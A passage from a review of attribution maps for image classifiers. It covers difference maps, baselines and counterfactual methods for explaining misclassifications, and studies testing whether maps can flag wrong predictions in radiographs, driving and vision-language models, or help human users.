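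Their own method, CASE, takes the gradient for a class and removes the part it shares with the gradients for the three classes the network most often confuses with that class. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, as expected of a method designed to remove what classes share. On the VGG-19, hiding the brightest pixels in CASE's map lowered the network's confidence by 0.132, compared with 0.154 for the best older method. The pixels that separate two classes are not always the ones that raise a class score the most.

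### Subtracting one map from another

For integrated gradients (IG), the map of a difference between two logits is simply the difference between their maps. Suppose a classifier calls a cow a camel. Let D be the camel logit minus the cow logit. The slope of D is the camel slope minus the cow slope at every point, so

IGᵢ(D) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F_camel/∂xᵢ − ∂F_cow/∂xᵢ) dα = IGᵢ(camel) − IGᵢ(cow)

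where the slopes are those at x′ + α(x − x′). Both maps must use the same baseline, because otherwise they average slopes along different lines. By completeness, the values in the difference map add up to the camel's lead in the photograph minus its lead in the baseline.

With other methods, such as Grad-CAM, subtracting two finished maps can lose information. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so if a cell scores −2 for "camel" and −5 for "cow", both maps show zero even though the cell favours the camel by 3 points. Rescaling causes a similar problem, since software usually stretches each map to its own maximum before displaying it. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), which uses class activation maps (relatives of Grad-CAM) to train two-class networks, avoids this by subtracting the raw maps and rescaling only the result.

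Another good reason to prefer the difference between two logits is that adding the same amount to every logit can't affect the difference map, because the amount cancels. The addition also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the picture. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that somebody could therefore give the gradients of a single logit almost any pattern without changing a single prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network whose logits all depend strongly on one corner of its last grid of features.

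Mapping the probability also removes the added amount. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the result as a weighted contrast with the other classes. The gradient of the predicted class's probability p is

p × (slope of its logit − average slope of all the logits, weighted by probability)

With only two classes, the gradient of the predicted class's probability, p, is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p). With more classes, it combines the contrasts between the predicted class and each other class, weighted by the other classes' probabilities. At the average probabilities in the bark study, 0.55 for the predicted species and 0.20 for the true species, the true species would supply only 44 per cent of the contrast, and other species would supply the rest. The difference between two logits is therefore a more direct way to compare two classes.

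Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply IG to the difference between two classes' logits, but score visual concepts instead of pixels. They extract ten concepts per class from a ResNet50's second-to-last layer and use the absence of all of them as the baseline. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out in the difference. One concept counted strongly towards "foxhound", which the ordinary ranking of concepts for "beagle" did not reveal. For beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often, more concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

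These scores were supported by an experiment across 202 pairs of classes, in which removing the highest-ranked concepts from the network's features shifted the difference between the logits in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. But the experiment tested how the network separates classes in general, not whether the scores explain individual mistakes.

### A cow on sand

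Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a classifier that has seen cows mostly in grassy fields and may call a cow in a desert a camel. A picture with two patches is enough to show what a map could reveal about this error. The patch o contains the animal and b contains the sand, and both have a value of 1. The logits are:

- cow = 2o + b = 3
- camel = o + 3b = 4

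The camel wins by one point. With a baseline of zero for both patches, the IG maps are:

| Map | Object | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class (cow) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Predicted class (camel) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference (camel minus cow) | −1 | +2 | 1 |

The map of the true class looks normal, with most of the attribution on the animal. The map of the predicted class highlights the sand, but it also suggests that the animal contributed to the error. Only the difference map shows that the animal supported the correct class over the predicted one, and that the sand outweighed it. Removing the sand confirms this, since the classifier then favours cow by 2 to 1.

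Rescaling the two class maps before subtracting them would distort the result. Scaling each map to a maximum of 1 gives a difference of about −0.67 for the object and +0.5 for the sandy background. The object then seems to matter more than the background, and the values seem to favour the cow.

The choice of baseline can hide the cause completely. These are the difference maps for three baselines:

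| Baseline | Object | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither patch | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Sand without the animal | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Animal without the sand | 0 | +2 | 2 |

If the baseline already contains the sand, the background gets zero and the map no longer shows the cause of the error. It shows only the animal's −1, which favors the correct class. The camel map is even more misleading because it now has 1 for the object and 0 for the background, which wrongly suggests that the classifier mistook the animal's own appearance for a camel's.

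Nobody would choose this baseline on purpose, but a blurred copy of the photograph and a single-colour baseline roughly matching the sand are both close to it.

### Baselines from the true class

The last row of the table uses a baseline that differs from the photograph only in what caused the error. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) try to produce such baselines automatically. For a misclassified photograph, their baseline is a realistic image, as similar to the photograph as possible, that the classifier assigns to the true class.

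One objection to subtracting maps is that it isn't enough with an all-zero baseline. The score for the other class may stay near zero all the way from the baseline to the photograph, so its map would be nearly empty and subtracting it would change little. This objection is fair for the probabilities of a confident classifier, but it applies less to logits and to mistakes in which the true class was a close second.

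GANMEX uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Training rewards the generator for pictures that look real, that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, that the generator can turn back into the original, and that differ from the original in few pixels. When Shih and colleagues trained a GAN without the classifier and then randomised the classifier's weights, the baselines and maps stayed the same, so the maps could not have been explaining that classifier.

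For example, to explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped stroke that the digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The map highlights only those changes. When the classifier mistook a ship in a photograph for an aeroplane, the highlighted areas suggested that the ship's pointed front and the lack of a sea horizon caused the error. A black baseline has no horizon either, so it would be poorly suited to revealing that one is missing.

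Shih and colleagues also measured the maps on pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, treating each combination of object and scene as a separate class. For two classes with the same scene, the map should highlight the object, and for two with the same object, it should highlight the scene. They divided the average attribution in the shared area by the average in the area that differs, so lower values are better:

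| Baseline for IG | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

With an all-zero baseline, the object got more than twice as much attribution per pixel as the scene, even when only the scene could distinguish the classes. GANMEX had the best result in both columns, but its ratio of 1.027 means the object still got slightly more. GANMEX is therefore much better than an all-zero baseline for checking whether the background caused an error, but it is not yet reliable. Random training images did almost as well and don't require a GAN.

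A deeper problem is that a picture can have several near neighbours in the true class. In the cow example, the generator could remove the sand, and the map would attribute the error to the background. The generator could instead leave the sand and make the animal twice as cow-like, raising o from 1 to 2. Both logits would then be 5, and the difference map would give the object +1 and the sand 0, attributing the error to an animal that didn't look enough like a cow. Both maps are correct for their baselines. Which one the user gets depends on which change is easier for the generator to make, so users should always look at the baseline alongside the map.

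The method also needs enough training images for each class, and the experiments used small images or few classes. Shih and colleagues list handling large numbers of classes as an open problem, so the method is hard to apply to ImageNet.

### Tracing an error through the network's filters

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, start from the network's parameters instead of the picture. Their method, parameter-space saliency, finds the convolutional filters most closely involved in an error, and then the pixels that affect those filters. It has three steps:

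1. Compute how steeply the error for the correct label would change with each parameter, and average the sizes of these slopes over each filter.
2. Compare each filter's value with its usual value on other pictures, so that filters with unusually high values for this picture stand out.
3. Use gradients to find the pixels that most affect the ten filters that stand out most.

The method uses no baseline image, so it doesn't overlook pixels that match a baseline's colour, but it does require the correct label. Levin and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 by switching off the top filters for each image. This corrected at most 12 per cent of the network's errors on the ImageNet validation set, with about 30 filters switched off. Switching off random filters corrected fewer. The top filters therefore contribute to many errors, though most errors remained when they were switched off.

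Levin and colleagues' main example is a great white shark that the network classified as a killer whale. The map highlighted a seal and a boat. Masking all the most highlighted areas corrected the prediction, but masking the seal alone only reduced the probability of "killer whale". They then pasted the seal and boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, though by only 3.75 per cent on average. They suspect that the network associates boats with killer whales because many of the training pictures contain similar structures.

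They also looked for different types of mistake among errors where masking the top 5 per cent of pixels raised the confidence in the correct class by at least 25 per cent. They found these types:

- **Another object:** the network named something else in the picture.
- **Misleading features:** part of the object itself confused the network. Masking a dog's ears, for instance, led it to the correct breed.
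- **Background:** the surroundings triggered the error.
- **Wrong label:** the network's answer was better than the dataset's.

Masking the top 5 per cent of pixels corrected the prediction in every example illustrating these types. Those examples came from a group selected because masking helped, so they don't show how often it corrects errors in general. In other photographs, the map concentrated on the object, and masking it made the correct class less likely.

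In a broader test, a ResNet-50 was trained on half of the ImageNet training set. The test used images it misclassified from the other half that came with a box marking the object. Masking the most highlighted areas outside the object raised the average confidence in the correct class and lowered it for the wrong one. Masking the same number of random pixels had no significant effect on either. This is better evidence that things around the object contribute to errors, although masking a solid patch disturbs an image differently from masking scattered pixels.

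### Two objects and wrong labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a network that correctly names another object in the picture is marked wrong. Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball could easily have caused such an error. An ordinary map of the predicted class is useful here. In the examples from Levin and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted the other object more tightly than their own method did. A difference map should be positive on one object and negative on the other. The remedy is to accept both answers rather than change the classifier.

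Wrong labels are more troublesome for methods that take the label as given. If a dataset labels a camel as a cow and the network classifies it as a camel, the difference map explains why the network scored the correct class higher. Parameter-space saliency will still identify filters as the source of an error, although they may be working correctly. A person therefore has to check the label before reading the map, and labels can be difficult to check for medical scans or similar dog breeds.

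### Finding a region that corrects the prediction

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ask which part of a misclassified image, given alone, would lead the network to the correct answer. Their method, LIMA, divides the image either into 49 superpixels or into regions produced by Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts. It then ranks the regions by adding them one at a time.

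At each step, LIMA selects the region that most improves a combined score. The largest part of this score measures how closely the network's features for the revealed regions match the true class. The rest measures how much this match weakens when those regions are removed from the full image, how certain the prediction is, and how different the regions are from one another.

Chen and colleagues gave LIMA the true labels of misclassified pictures and revealed the regions in ranked order on an empty background, as in an insertion test. They recorded the highest confidence in the true class with up to a quarter of the picture visible. The table compares LIMA with RISE, the random-mask method. CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind are large models that connect pictures with text, and QuiltNet is a medical model of the same kind.

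| Network | Pictures | RISE | LIMA, superpixels | LIMA, Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | ImageNet | 0.271 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| ImageBind | ImageNet | 0.243 | 0.535 | 0.664 |
| LanguageBind | ImageNet | 0.097 | 0.384 | 0.540 |
| ResNet-101 | Birds | 0.241 | 0.368 | 0.387 |
| MobileNetV2 | Birds | 0.234 | 0.347 | 0.534 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Birds | 0.296 | 0.367 | 0.414 |
| QuiltNet | Lung tissue | 0.499 | 0.622 | – |

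LIMA also had much higher insertion scores. On CLIP, it scored 0.479 with superpixels and 0.415 with Segment Anything, compared with 0.183 for RISE. Segment Anything sometimes produces regions so large that they mix helpful and harmful evidence, which may explain why it scored lower than superpixels.

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the older methods did worse because regions interfere with one another more in misclassified pictures. In ImageBind, adding a region caused a sudden large drop in the match with the true class more often for 1,000 misclassified pictures than for 1,000 correctly classified ones. RISE averages a region's effect over many random combinations, so effects that help in one combination and hurt in another can cancel out. The drops are only indirect support for this explanation.

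Much of the gap probably arises because LIMA optimises almost exactly what the test measures. It chooses regions by how well they match the true class, and the test then measures confidence in that class. When Chen and colleagues removed the true-class match from the score used to choose regions, the result for ImageBind with superpixels fell from 0.535 to 0.082.

Chen and colleagues also describe the regions as evidence about what would reverse the prediction, not as identified causes of the error. In the cow example, LIMA would reveal the animal first, and the classifier would correctly predict "cow". That shows that the classifier can recognise the cow, but the cause of the error is in the part still hidden. The step where the prediction switches back to "camel" is more informative, because the sand has just appeared.

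### Causes that are not in the photograph

A classifier can mislabel an image because a feature it relies on is missing. Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, and then often mistook sheep for cows in test pictures without it. Their Grad-CAM map for one of these errors mainly highlighted the sheep, although the cause was the missing square.

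A small example shows why IG would usually miss it too. Let s stand for the animal and r for the red square, with a sheep logit of s + 3r and a cow logit of 2s. In a picture with s = 1 and r = 0, the cow logit is 2 and the sheep logit is 1, so the classifier picks cow. With a baseline of zero, the difference map gives the animal +1 and the square 0, because the square is missing from both the picture and the baseline.

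Bacha and George conclude that finding such causes requires looking at the training data, which is true for methods that examine only the photograph. Methods that use a baseline can also find them if the baseline contains the missing feature. If the baseline contains the square and no animal, the difference map gives the square's position +3, which correctly identifies the square's absence as the main reason for "cow". Expected gradients with training images as baselines might therefore detect the problem, though Bacha and George did not try it. But the map would highlight an ordinary-looking corner of the photograph, and the user would have to look at the baselines to learn what was missing.

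Training feature attribution makes maps of training pictures instead of the test picture. It first finds training pictures that would push the network's parameters in a similar or opposite direction to the test picture. It then uses gradients to find the pixels in those training pictures that most affect this similarity. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. For another sheep, which a network had classified as a dog, the method found a picture of a dalmatian and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep, and highlighted the dog in the second one.

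Beyond these individual examples, Bacha and George ran a larger test with small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. They added a coloured square to a growing share of the dog pictures in the training data. The more dog pictures had the square, the more the method's maps of the training pictures concentrated on it. But the misclassified test pictures were ships with the same square pasted in, so the cause was visible and an ordinary map might have found it. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the method finds causes that are absent from the misclassified picture.

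The missing feature can also be part of the object itself. Levin and colleagues grouped errors that involved similar filters and found a set of photographs in which the network had confused beagles and basset hounds with each other. Leg length is one of the main differences between the breeds, and these photographs either showed the dog from a high angle or left out its legs.

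## Can a map signal that a prediction is wrong?

The methods in the previous section start from an image known to be misclassified. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether a prediction is wrong, so any warning has to come from the image and the network. Many people hope a map can provide one, because a prediction seems less trustworthy when the map highlights an odd part of the image.

### Turning a map into a warning score

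To test this idea, researchers reduce each map to one number, such as the share of attribution that falls on the object, and check whether correct predictions get higher numbers than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the number separates correct from wrong predictions perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong predictions tend to score higher.

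For example, suppose three correct predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.3. The correct prediction scores higher in four of the six correct-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

A map with an AUC above 0.5 is useful only if it reveals errors that the network's confidence doesn't. That confidence is available without extra computation and already gives some warning, because predictions that only just pass the classifier's threshold are wrong more often than those that pass it easily.

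### Average maps of correct and wrong predictions

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared average maps of correct and wrong predictions on synthetic pictures and chest X-rays. Each synthetic picture contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many. In the training pictures, a small box always appeared in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. The test pictures reversed this, so a network that had learned to use the box ranked them exactly backwards.

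The X-ray tasks had similarly misleading training data. In the task of detecting an enlarged heart, 90 per cent of the positive training images came from one of two image collections. In the task of detecting pneumonia, 90 per cent came from one of two camera views. The test images reversed both patterns.

The average IG maps for correct and wrong predictions were clearly different on the synthetic pictures, but Viviano and colleagues saw no such difference on the X-rays.

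This is fairly weak evidence that X-ray maps contain no signal. The comparison was by eye, and averaging can hide differences between individual maps. If some errors came from the shoulders and others from the abdomen, the average would blur them together. This was less of a problem with the synthetic pictures, where the box was always in one of two places. The X-ray maps also used only an all-zero baseline.

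### Training networks to look in the right place

The main experiments in the same paper concern whole networks instead of single predictions. If maps reveal bad habits, a network trained to look in the right place should have better maps and also perform better on the reversed test images. Viviano and colleagues marked the relevant region of each training image, using radiologists' boxes for pneumonia and a simple circle that left out the image edges for the heart task. They then tried five ways of making a ResNet-18 ignore the rest:

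- **Masked** shuffles the pixels outside the region during training.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal features for the full image and for the shuffled version.
- **Adversarial** trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the classifier to fool it.
- **GradMask** penalises gradients of the difference between the two class logits outside the region.
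- **RRR** ("right for the right reasons") penalises gradients of the summed log probabilities there.

The table shows how well each network ranked the reversed test images (AUC) and how much the highlights in its IG maps overlapped the marked region. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
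|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods improved performance, but better maps did not reliably go with better predictions. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell to 0.02. GradMask improved the overlap but did no better than guessing. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between disease and image source, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for the heart task and 0.76 for pneumonia. GradMask still improved the heart maps, but its AUC of 0.94 was almost the same.

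On the synthetic pictures, overlap and performance mostly rose together. The exception was the Masked network, which classified the pictures well even though its maps still highlighted the box. It had never seen an intact box in training, so this looks like the same problem as with the watermark, which stood out on maps from networks trained without it.

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that maps can diagnose this kind of failure, partly because the misleading cue may lie inside the marked region. For example, a difference in exposure between two hospitals affects the lungs as much as the shoulders, so a network can use it while its map looks perfect. The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain the result, because plain gradients, which have no baseline, showed an equally weak relationship. However, the datasets were small and the reversals were extreme.

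### Chest radiographs at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, directly tested whether maps can warn of errors. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT) on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on radiographs from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, the networks made a separate decision about whether each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, was present, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

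A network flags a finding when its score passes a threshold tuned on NIH data. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map by its concentration on the chest, which is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A uniform map has a concentration of 1. If the chest fills half the image and gets 80 per cent of the attribution, the concentration is 1.6. The main measure of confidence was the decision margin, the distance between the network's score and its threshold.

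For distinguishing correct from wrong flags at NIH, the concentration of the Grad-CAM map had an AUC of 0.484 for the DenseNet and 0.524 for the ViT, compared with 0.646 and 0.660 for the margin. The maps usually looked sensible whether or not the flag was right. The DenseNet's median concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at every site.

Next, they built an error detector from two measures of confidence, the margin and the change in the prediction when the radiograph is mirrored. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without concentration as an extra input, and compared the two versions on all the other patients.

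| Network | Site | AUC of concentration alone | Change in AUC from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | NIH | 0.484 | +0.0022 |
| DenseNet | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.0087 |
| DenseNet | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.0233 |
| ViT | NIH | 0.524 | +0.0002 |
| ViT | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.0048 |
| ViT | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.0017 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in any row, so any benefit from this measure would be too small to matter. The classifier's confidence was only a modest signal, but keeping the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of flags that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

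### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

Adding concentration made the detector worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi, even though concentration was informative there. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that a flag was correct. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, with AUCs of 0.496 and 0.454 at NIH and 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

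Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose maps for finding A are always more concentrated than maps for finding B, and each network flags both equally often. At the first hospital, 30 per cent of the A flags and 50 per cent of the B flags are correct, so concentration has an AUC of about 0.40. At a second hospital, 60 per cent of the A flags and 30 per cent of the B flags are correct, and the AUC is about 0.65. But within each finding, the map does not help the user distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones at either hospital.

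The data fit this explanation fairly well. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, the DenseNet's median AUC for concentration was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Differences in labelling may also have contributed. Five radiologists had agreed on each label in Hanoi, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some NIH flags counted as wrong were probably right.

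Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the sign, but the gain for flags was only 0.0091, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Missed findings

A classifier can also miss a finding. When the DenseNet did not flag a finding, the concentration of its map had an AUC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives. These AUCs are far enough below 0.5 to be informative, since reversing the score turns 0.221 into 0.779.

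Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network found evidence in the chest but too little to pass the threshold. The margin already detects near misses, with an AUC of 0.697 to 0.842 for missed findings. Adding concentration to the detector fitted at NIH therefore raised the DenseNet's AUC by at most 0.0018.

Refitting with local labels at Stanford raised the AUC by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the ViT. But the researchers think a hospital should use such labels to retune its thresholds instead, which seems right given how badly the thresholds transferred. The DenseNet detected 0.8 per cent of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4 per cent at NIH, although it still ranked the Stanford cases well.

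### How a map can rearrange the score

In some networks, the map and the score come from exactly the same numbers. The DenseNet's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. The network averages each grid, multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results to a constant b, which gives the logit z:

z = b + w₁ × average(A₁) + w₂ × average(A₂) + …

A class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging. Its value in each cell is

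M(cell) = w₁ × A₁(cell) + w₂ × A₂(cell) + …

The average of M over all the cells equals the sum in the first formula, which is z − b. If a map had four cells, with values of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the logit would be b + 2 no matter which cell held the 5. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM produces the same map up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero.

A confident wrong flag therefore comes with a strong map by construction, just as a confident correct one does. Completeness has a similar effect for IG because it ties the total attribution to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues considered completeness desirable when people use the score as a number, for instance to set an insurance premium, but people can't tell from the total that the number is wrong.

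Only the location of the evidence could add information beyond the margin. Concentration measures location, and among flags its correlations with the margin were no larger than 0.15, but it was little help in telling whether a flag was correct. Results were similar for the ViT, whose score doesn't come from averaging grids in this way.

### Other baselines and finer measures

Chapagai and colleagues did not test standard IG or vary any baseline. Their SHAP maps used expected gradients with 50 NIH radiographs as baselines, even for patients in Hanoi. Such a map reflects how a Hanoi radiograph differs from American ones, which can include differences in framing and exposure unrelated to disease. Baselines from the local hospital might reduce the influence of these differences. Their LIME maps replaced hidden patches with zero, and another fill colour could have changed those maps too.

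Concentration on the chest is also a crude measure, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still scores well. The maps often missed the finding itself. On Stanford radiographs, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1 per cent with the ViT, compared with 88.8 per cent for other radiologists. But scoring maps against outlines requires someone to have already located the finding. Disagreement between attribution methods can be measured without an outline and was large in this study, but the researchers did not test it as a warning signal.

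### Studies that found a useful signal

Bitew, Almaw and colleagues report a small gain over classifier confidence for detecting wrong predictions in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026). Their classifiers identified two species of malaria parasite in small crops from images of blood smears. They counted how many of three maps (Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) agreed with a box drawn around the parasite. A map agreed if its brightest quarter had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the box.

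Accuracy rose from 73.8 per cent when no map agreed to 89.5 per cent when all three did. These figures include crops from the classifiers' training data. On 60 separate test images, however, adding the number of agreeing maps to confidence still raised the AUC from 0.812 to 0.836.

The agreement rule partly measures the size of the parasite. Since the highlighted area is always a quarter of the crop, an overlap of 0.5 is possible only if the box covers between an eighth and a half of it. No map, however good, can support a prediction about a parasite outside that range, and such parasites may also be harder to classify. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that size affects the overlap. Their test also needs boxes, which a new patient's images would not have unless a detector supplied them. All the images came from one public dataset, and a study at a single site could not have revealed a reversal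 like the DenseNet's.

Wen, Sorenson and Ehrlich (2021), in *ReLaX*, propose flagging retinal scans for which Grad-CAM gives an unusual share of attribution to any layer of the retina. Their classifier made only two errors on 968 test scans. In one, a layer's share was 5.8 standard deviations from its usual value, which would have been a clear warning. In the other, no layer's share was more than 1.74 standard deviations away, and many correct predictions would deviate at least that much in one of the seven layers. Two errors are far too few to support the method, and the paper does not compare it with flagging scans by the classifier's confidence.

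Two studies of self-driving systems did not assume which parts of an image a network should use. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict steering errors from the first network's maps. On straight roads and gentle turns, this second network caught 42 per cent of the large errors, compared with 18 per cent for a version trained on the camera images. On the sharpest turns, both caught 68 per cent. The paper doesn't give the rate of false alarms or compare the maps with the steering network's uncertainty.

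*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used unusual heatmaps as a warning of failure in a driving simulator. It predicted 98 per cent of failures up to three seconds ahead and outperformed an older failure predictor.

A later comparison with uncertainty methods was much less favourable to ThirdEye. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) scored predictors on a measure that combines failures caught with false alarms and gives more weight to the failures. ThirdEye scored 66 out of 100. Ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several trained copies of the driving network, scored 90 to 94. ThirdEye still caught 88 per cent of failures, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. The heatmaps did contain a signal, but the ensembles gave a better one, though they require training and running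 several networks.

### Focused attention and wrong answers

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, offer another kind of heatmap, based on their attention weights. These weights control how much information each step of the computation takes from each part of the picture. A part can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer much, so attention is not the same as attribution. Attention maps also don't use a baseline.

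Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested whether focused attention correlates with correct answers in three fairly small open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with the number of separate areas of attention (0.001) or with how widely the attention was spread (−0.012). Attention did matter to the computation, since hiding the most attended 30 per cent of the picture lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma.

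In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar. It answered "No", although the dog's red collar was plainly visible. Its attention was concentrated in a single area, more so than for about 85 per cent of the other pictures, but it gave the answer a probability of only 54.6 per cent, which would have been a better warning than the heatmap.

Confidence was not always a reliable alternative, however. On a test that asked whether an object was present, its AUC was 0.53 to 0.55 for the three models, hardly better than the 0.50 for attention. A separate network trained on LLaVA's attention from all 32 layers reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but a person could not easily see it in a heatmap. Asking LLaVA the same question ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave 0.784.

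## Studies of people who use the maps

An attribution map could help a person notice an error even if no number computed from the map would reveal it, because the person also sees the photograph and knows what a barn looks like. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks with and without maps. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 such studies, most of them experiments with laypeople and everyday photographs.

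Of these 68 studies, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had none. Maps helped in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

### Tasks about the image and tasks about the classifier

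Maps often helped people with tasks about the classifier, such as guessing its answer or deciding whether it relies on a bad cue. They rarely helped with tasks about the image itself, such as naming a bird species or deciding whether a scan shows a disease. Thirty-seven studies used tasks about the classifier and 27 used tasks about the image, with four using both.

Maps could add little for easy images, since people can recognise a goldfinch without help. With hard images, people often have trouble even when they know where to look. In a study by Chu and colleagues (2020), maps didn't improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces. Müller suggests that the participants already knew to look at the wrinkles but didn't know how to estimate age from them.

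In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the classifier was right. A map of a correct prediction can direct a person to the relevant detail, but a map of a wrong one directs them to whatever caused the error. In tasks about the classifier, maps helped mostly when it was wrong. People usually knew the right answer already, and when a map highlighted something odd, they could see that the classifier might be wrong.

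Maps helped people in some cases, depending on the cause of the classifier's error. Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which people predicted a classifier's answers. Maps helped people spot a bias and learn how the classifier told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help people predict when the classifier would confuse two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

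Shen and Huang (2020) found another exception, which is harder to explain. They asked people to guess which wrong label a classifier had given to a picture, and maps made the guesses worse. This happened when the classifier had confused similar-looking things or had been misled by the background. Müller concludes that maps do help people understand errors caused by spurious features, which doesn't fit the background result very well. Perhaps the task was too demanding. People who see water highlighted can infer that the classifier probably used it, but not which of 1,000 classes it chose as a result.

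### Guessing the classifier's answer

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the larger experiments, with 631 participants. Each participant saw about 150 ImageNet photographs, each with two possible classes, and guessed which one a ResNet-50 had chosen. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, calling a barn a flagpole, for example. Participants never learned whether their guesses were right.

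Some groups saw maps, some saw example pictures from the training data, some saw both, and one saw neither. The maps came from a method equivalent to RISE. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the group with no explanations and for the groups that had class names, maps and well-chosen examples:

| Group | Network right | Network wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (76 people) | 85.3 | 32.5 | 49.8 |
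| Maps and examples (66 people) | 78.9 | 44.0 | 55.0 |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would give the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. This assumption predicts the network's answers well when the network is right but poorly when it is wrong.

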